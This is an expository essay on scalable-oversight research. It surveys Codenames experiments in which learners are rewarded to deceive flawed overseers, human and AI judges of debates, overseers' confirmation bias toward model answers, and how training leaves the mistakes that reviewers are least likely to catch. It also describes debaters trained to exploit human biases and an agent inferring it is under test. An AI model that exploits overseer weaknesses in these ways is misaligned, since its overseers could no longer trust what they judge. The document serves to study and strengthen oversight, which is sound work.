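Experimenters can sometimes reduce the ground truth they need by deliberately damaging an output. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes inserting a flaw into a model's answer. Experimenters don't need to know how good the original was, because the altered version is very probably worse, and they can use the pair to test whether the overseer can tell. The speaker warns that it is hard to make the inserted flaws natural, and presents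 training models to subvert oversight as the next step.

### Reading a good or a bad result

With an ordinary learner, a bad result like the negligent overseer's is informative, but a good one may only mean that the learner never found the flaw, as in EleutherAI's coding experiments. An adversarial learner that succeeds shows that the overseer can be fooled, but not that ordinary training would lead a model to fool it. The Codenames researchers conclude that when an experiment goes well without the adversarial incentive and badly with it, the incentive may have been needed to expose the weakness. That result should worry a developer a great deal if the model might deceive on purpose, and less if the model only follows the reward, as long as the exploit gets no more reward than honest work.

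As in meta-level adversarial evaluation, an adversarial learner's failure reflects well on the overseer only if the learner was capable of doing better. In Codenames, a simple search over eight random clues did more damage than the trained model, so even a learner rewarded for deceiving may not show how much damage is possible. Where outputs are short, experimenters can run a similar search as a check.

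*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a paper from 2025, gives a simple model of this dependence on ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats skill at a particular task as a function of general ability g:

- Below some level g₁, skill stays at its minimum. A toddler loses every game of chess.
- Between g₁ and g₂, skill rises in proportion to g.
- Above g₂, more ability brings no benefit. Two perfect players always draw at noughts and crosses.

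A learner whose skill at deceiving the overseer is below g₁ would fail at any value of α, and its failure would be almost no evidence about how a learner slightly above g₁ would do. Recchia and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which judges agreed with stronger consultants more often and became less accurate as a result. Whichever placement they use, experimenters should therefore repeat the test with learners of different sizes and look for the point at which the overseer begins to fail.

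### Cost, and harm from the incentive itself

Training with oversight protocols takes a lot of computation under either placement. In the Codenames runs with a robust overseer, the learner needed about 50 steps to reach a true score of 2.7 with direct scoring, 200 with consultancy and 300 with critiques. Each critique step also took about twice as much computation as a consultancy step, because two models were learning. Debate training at DeepMind was slow for similar reasons. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two players stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

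In return, the protocols reduce the overseer's work. A direct overseer needs about three comparisons to find the closest of four bad words and six more to check the good ones. Direct scoring averaged 8.96 comparisons per clue, against 4.52 for consultancy and 2.25 for critiques. With 60 good words and 40 bad ones, direct scoring would take 99 comparisons by the same method, while three critiques would still take at most three. In a game this small, the saving didn't help much. For a given number of comparisons, critiques led early in training, but direct scoring soon overtook them.

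An incentive also requires reference scores, and it produces a model that nobody would want to use. If the protocol works, an ordinary run at least produces a learner that does the task well.

The incentive can also harm training when the overseer has no flaw to exploit. An early version in Codenames changed the reward even when the two overseers agreed, and the learner did worse under a robust overseer. A reward of Ro − αRr, for example, could cause this, because it would give an honest learner a quarter of the usual reward at α = 0.75 and would favor the worst clues above α = 1. The researchers also tried using the true reward in place of Rr, and performance fell again. They attribute this to the protocols' unusual reward scale. For instance, if the overseer gave an honest list 8 and its clue had a true score of 4, the incentive would reward the difference as if it were successful deception.

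The final formula avoids both problems, but it amplifies random errors. If the overseer and the reference overseer make independent random errors of the same typical size, the errors in R are about 1.9 times that size at α = 0.75, since √(1.75² + 0.75²) ≈ 1.9. The reward for an honest improvement doesn't grow with them, so the learner needs about 3.6 times as many judgements to detect the improvement. The Codenames overseers made no random errors, but human overseers would. Experimenters can check for this kind of harm by running the incentive with the best overseer they have. If the true score falls with that overseer too, they can't attribute a fall under the flawed overseer to its flaws alone.

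## Whether simulated errors resemble human ones

A simulation's usefulness depends on how closely its errors match the ones people make. In Codenames, critiques corrected the errors of an overseer that skipped some of the bad words, but not those of a biased overseer that misjudged how similar those words were to the clue. This result is encouraging if the people who supervise AI systems err mostly by skimming, but if they err mostly in their final judgements, critiques would leave most of their errors in place. A developer who had tested only the skimming overseer would not expect this.

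In AlpacaFarm, training methods ranked almost identically under simulated and human feedback. That doesn't settle whether simulated errors resemble human ones, because two overseers can agree on a ranking while making different mistakes. A better test is to give people and their simulated counterparts the same task and compare their errors.

### One set of debates, two kinds of judge

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology. One pair concerned US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Someone who believes such aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. A judge picked a statement, read the debate and picked again.

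The 507 human participants were spread over five versions of the experiment, and about half of them began with a false general belief about their topic. To imitate the participants, the researchers wrote a true or false general belief into the AI judges' instructions. The table shows how often each kind of judge was right.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
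| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 60.1% |

The changes for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. The models differed most when their instructions contained a false belief. With those instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy as a judge from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. An experimenter who used only one of these models to simulate misinformed people could have concluded that debate corrects false beliefs or that it entrenches them, depending on the model.

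One reason may be that the AI judges weren't misinformed in the way people are. Without the added beliefs, the same five models were right 85% to 93% of the time before any debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. A judge given a false belief therefore usually had to contradict the answer it would otherwise have given. Its instructions also told it to judge from the assigned perspective, but to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how each model handled this conflict rather than a change of belief.

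The human result is less certain than it looks in the table. These participants initially scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of their gain may come from people who guessed badly the first time. A separate group who heard from a single AI consultant went from 51% to 49%, but with around a hundred people or fewer in each group, the 9-point gap between the two groups' final scores could be chance. Another group, who read a debate before a group discussion, improved by a similar amount, from 52% to 63%, but that gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence that simulated judges vary is stronger than the evidence for how much debate helps people.

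### Errors that come from knowing the model's answer

The judges in that experiment already held their false beliefs before it began. Oversight can also create errors, because an overseer often knows what the learner has claimed. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues examined this in older data and two experiments of their own.

The older data came from the 2022 sandwiching study, in which people working with a chatbot outscored both the chatbot and people working alone. On the specialised-knowledge questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. A replication showed the same pattern, but the reading task did not. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot on the rest. Someone who knew 25 answers in 100 and copied a model that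 was right on two-thirds of the others would score 75%, as the participants did, without noticing any of the model's mistakes. Their advantage over the chatbot would shrink as models come to know everything their overseers know. The message counts are indirect evidence, though, because people probably also send more messages about questions that are hard for everyone.

For their first experiment, the researchers chose questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, because participants would know little about them. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and arranged for its initial answer to be correct on three of the four. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting.

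Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after the chat, which is lower than they would have scored by copying the model every time. Reading both arguments did not significantly change overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis it helped when the model was wrong.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave people better conditions. They hired 106 freelancers, paid them $17.50 per question, and had each research 48 questions on the web for about 20 minutes apiece. All participants received GPT-4's answer to each question, which was again right 75% of the time, and half also received its suggestions for what to look up. Participants scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

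Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened in the second wave, when the researchers paid an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think that participants became more confident in the conclusion whenever they confirmed any part of the model's explanation. In one Lojban question, for example, both possible translations began with the same words for "At the funeral, I". A participant who looked those words up would find that the model had translated them correctly, but this wouldn't help them tell which answer was right.

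Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and scored 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored lower than nearly all of those participants. The group is too small to show that people do better alone, but it raises the possibility that seeing the model's answer moved able researchers' scores towards the model's. The version published in 2026 limits the null results to the simple protocols tested and adds that they provide little evidence about scalable oversight more broadly.

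These errors are hard to capture with a fixed rule. B-Pref's teachers and the Codenames overseers judge the same way whether or not they know what the learner believes. An experimenter could program an overseer to shift its confidence, using figures from the first experiment. Chatting raised the log-odds that participants gave to the model's initial answer by an average of 1.51 when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. With these shifts, an overseer that started at 50% would give a right answer a probability of 82% and a wrong one 69%.

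The gap between those two figures depends on the model, however. In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several of its replies, or both. A model that could defend a false answer consistently would offer fewer such clues, so a simulated overseer based on these figures would probably reject that model's false answers more often than people would.

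### Measuring human error closely enough to copy it

To copy a person's errors, an experimenter has to separate how well the person can tell true from false and how readily the person accepts a claim. Psychologists do this with signal detection theory. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true claims that a judge accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false claims accepted. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The measure d′ is z(hit rate) minus z(false alarm rate). Suppose one judge accepts 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones, while another accepts 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, but the second accepts about three times as many false claims because that judge is more willing to accept any claim.

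One proposal would apply this to debate. Researchers would ask the judge to rate each smaller claim in the debate as true or false and to state a confidence, rather than recording only who won. A second measure, meta-d′, would measure how well that confidence distinguishes the judge's right ratings from the wrong ones. It is in the same units as d′, so a ratio of meta-d′ to d′ well below 1 means the judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether the ratings are right. The proposal also includes a debater trained on data from psychology experiments to exploit human biases, and another model trained on the same data to flag claims that do so. The proposal reports no results, and it is unclear whether a model trained on short psychology tasks could recognise manipulation in free-form argument.

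Even accurate values of d′ and meta-d′ would not be enough to build a realistic overseer, because they are averages over many claims. A program that matched them but erred at random would not reproduce the pattern in which claims people get wrong, and a learner could average its errors out. The experimenter would need separate values for each recognisable kind of claim. Estimating a 50% acceptance rate to within 5 percentage points takes nearly 400 judgements, so ten kinds of claim, each in true and false versions, would take almost 8,000.

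*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, uses a model of human error to correct real feedback instead of generating simulated feedback. It adjusts the Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind B-Pref's preference rule, for how closely an annotator's choices are expected to match what that annotator values. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting reward models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did. The correction is limited by how accurately the method describes the annotators.

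AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda lists what researchers would need to find out about human judges. The two sets of human experiments described above bear on several of its questions:

| AISI's question | Results from people |
|---|---|
| Does pooling several raters help? | Majority votes by small groups rose from 43% to 63% correct after a debate (Carro and colleagues) |
| Does it help to weight ratings by confidence? | Weighted votes rose from 46% to 65%, barely better than simple majorities (Carro and colleagues) |
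| Does discussion help? | Accuracy was 63% after a debate and 62% after people had also discussed it (Carro and colleagues) |
| Does it help to question the strong model? | People improved from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75% (Recchia and colleagues) |
| Does more time to reflect help? | Neither study varied the time on its own |
| Do people ignore weaker AI assistants or over-rely on them? | Neither study tested this |

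Carro and colleagues also found that, after a debate, judgements people held with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements. Consultancy in the same study raised confidence without improving accuracy, so people's confidence may be a better guide to accuracy after they have heard both sides. If so, an experimenter couldn't measure how well confidence predicts accuracy under one protocol and reuse the figure for another.

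Groups of people may be even harder to simulate than individuals. When Carro and colleagues had seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss their verdicts, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%. With seven judges drawn from several models, it rose from 58% to 64%. Those judges also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain. Still, copies of one model may be a poor substitute for a group of people whose errors only partly overlap.

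AISI's agenda also raises the possibility that human auditors will struggle to stay attentive enough to catch a rare fault when nearly all the work they see is fine. If so, their false negative rate rises as faults become rarer. A simulated overseer with a fixed false negative rate would not reproduce this, even if researchers had measured that rate carefully on a balanced test.

### Assuming only a limit on the errors

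Theorists have tried to avoid needing a full description of human error. In a 2025 post for UK AISI, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving models the human as a random function:

H: X → ΔY

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. H(x) is a distribution because the same person may answer the same question differently at different times. M is a procedure that consults H, typically by splitting a large question into a tree of smaller ones and asking the human the questions at the ends of the branches. Running all of M is impractical, so the debaters must establish its result while the human answers only a few of the questions. The method relies on the claim that M(H), the full procedure with this fallible human in it, is safe.

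If H answers a question correctly 80% of the time, the majority of 25 answers is wrong only about once in 2,700 attempts. If H is right only 20% of the time, the majority is almost always wrong, so M has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

Irving's proposal assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, without assuming which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may change the human's answers however he likes on any set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every such set of errors. According to a comment on the UK AISI alignment team's agenda, the protocol should report uncertainty when errors within this limit could flip the answer.

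For example, suppose μ covers 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can rewrite ten answers. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, Bob rewrites it and she loses. If she has 11 arguments that are each sufficient alone and depend on different questions, Bob can't defeat them all.

A commenter on Irving's post pointed out that, on a specialised topic, the questions that matter may make up less than ε of the total. If only eight of the 1,000 questions bear on Alice's statement, Bob can rewrite all eight, and she loses even if she is right and the human would have answered every one correctly. The protocol would then be safe but useless on that topic.

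Bob's set of questions could also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests taking a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Each query would restart from the same snapshot so that the answers stay consistent. Sampling questions from μ would show whether Cliff rejects too many. But Cliff would have to work out his whole strategy before the debate, and Irving doesn't yet know how to remove that requirement.

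Experimenters would still have to choose ε and μ. When a commenter asked how anyone could verify ε without true answers, the reply gave two options. One is to put far more resources into a sample of questions, for instance by giving teams of experts extra time, which works only if μ is known. The other is to raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on useful work and then lower it slightly. This bases ε on how much error the protocol can tolerate, which could be far below the true error rate.

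Later theory also needs evidence about people. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives guarantees that depend on two numbers each application must supply: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler debate protocol for problems whose answers are sufficiently stable, and proves that the protocol is, in a technical sense, the best possible without further assumptions about the structure of human judgements. Better guarantees would therefore need facts about human error that researchers have only begun to collect.

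### Errors that move during training

Even if researchers measured human errors accurately, training would still change which errors matter. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the mistakes that survive training will be mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

A simple example shows what this does to a measured error rate. An agent makes 100 mistakes, 80 of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 20 of a kind that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers catch 74. Training then removes each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, which leaves 8 of the first kind and 18 of the second:

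| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes made | 100 | 26 |
| Mistakes caught | 74 | 9 |
| Share caught | 74% | 35% |
| Mistakes missed | 26 | 17 |

The agent has improved, and reviewers miss fewer mistakes than before. But a developer who sees reviewers catch nine mistakes and still assumes a catch rate of 74% will estimate that there were 12 in all and that reviewers missed three. They actually missed 17. The reviewers haven't changed. If training also rewards the agent for finding new mistakes that pass review, the number missed can rise too.

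A simulated overseer can reproduce this if it applies a fixed rule, as the grader that forgets to carry did when its error rate rose from 10% to 100%. It can't if its error rate is fixed, because it then misses the same share of mistakes whatever the learner does. Even with a fixed rule, the learner can exploit only the weaknesses that the rule contains. A simulation fitted to human judgements of ordinary work will be least reliable on the unusual outputs that training favours, because the data included few or no examples of people judging them.

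Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make some mistakes that people rarely make, and so rarely look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", and the model under evaluation could learn from it that it is being tested. Agents that share weights and training data may also repeat one another's mistakes, so ten papers that appear to support a conclusion independently could all be wrong for the same reason. A simulated overseer whose errors are independent across outputs would make such evidence look stronger than it is.

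In Carro and colleagues' study, the debaters defended assigned statements and weren't trained against the judges, so the improvement in human accuracy reflects average arguments, not the most misleading ones a trained debater could find. To learn how people fare against a trained learner, researchers would have to show them its outputs on tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using sandwiching tasks, or research finished too recently for the agent to have learned the result. Researchers could then add the new errors to the simulated overseer and train the learner again, but they would have to repeat the human measurements each time the learner's behaviour changed.
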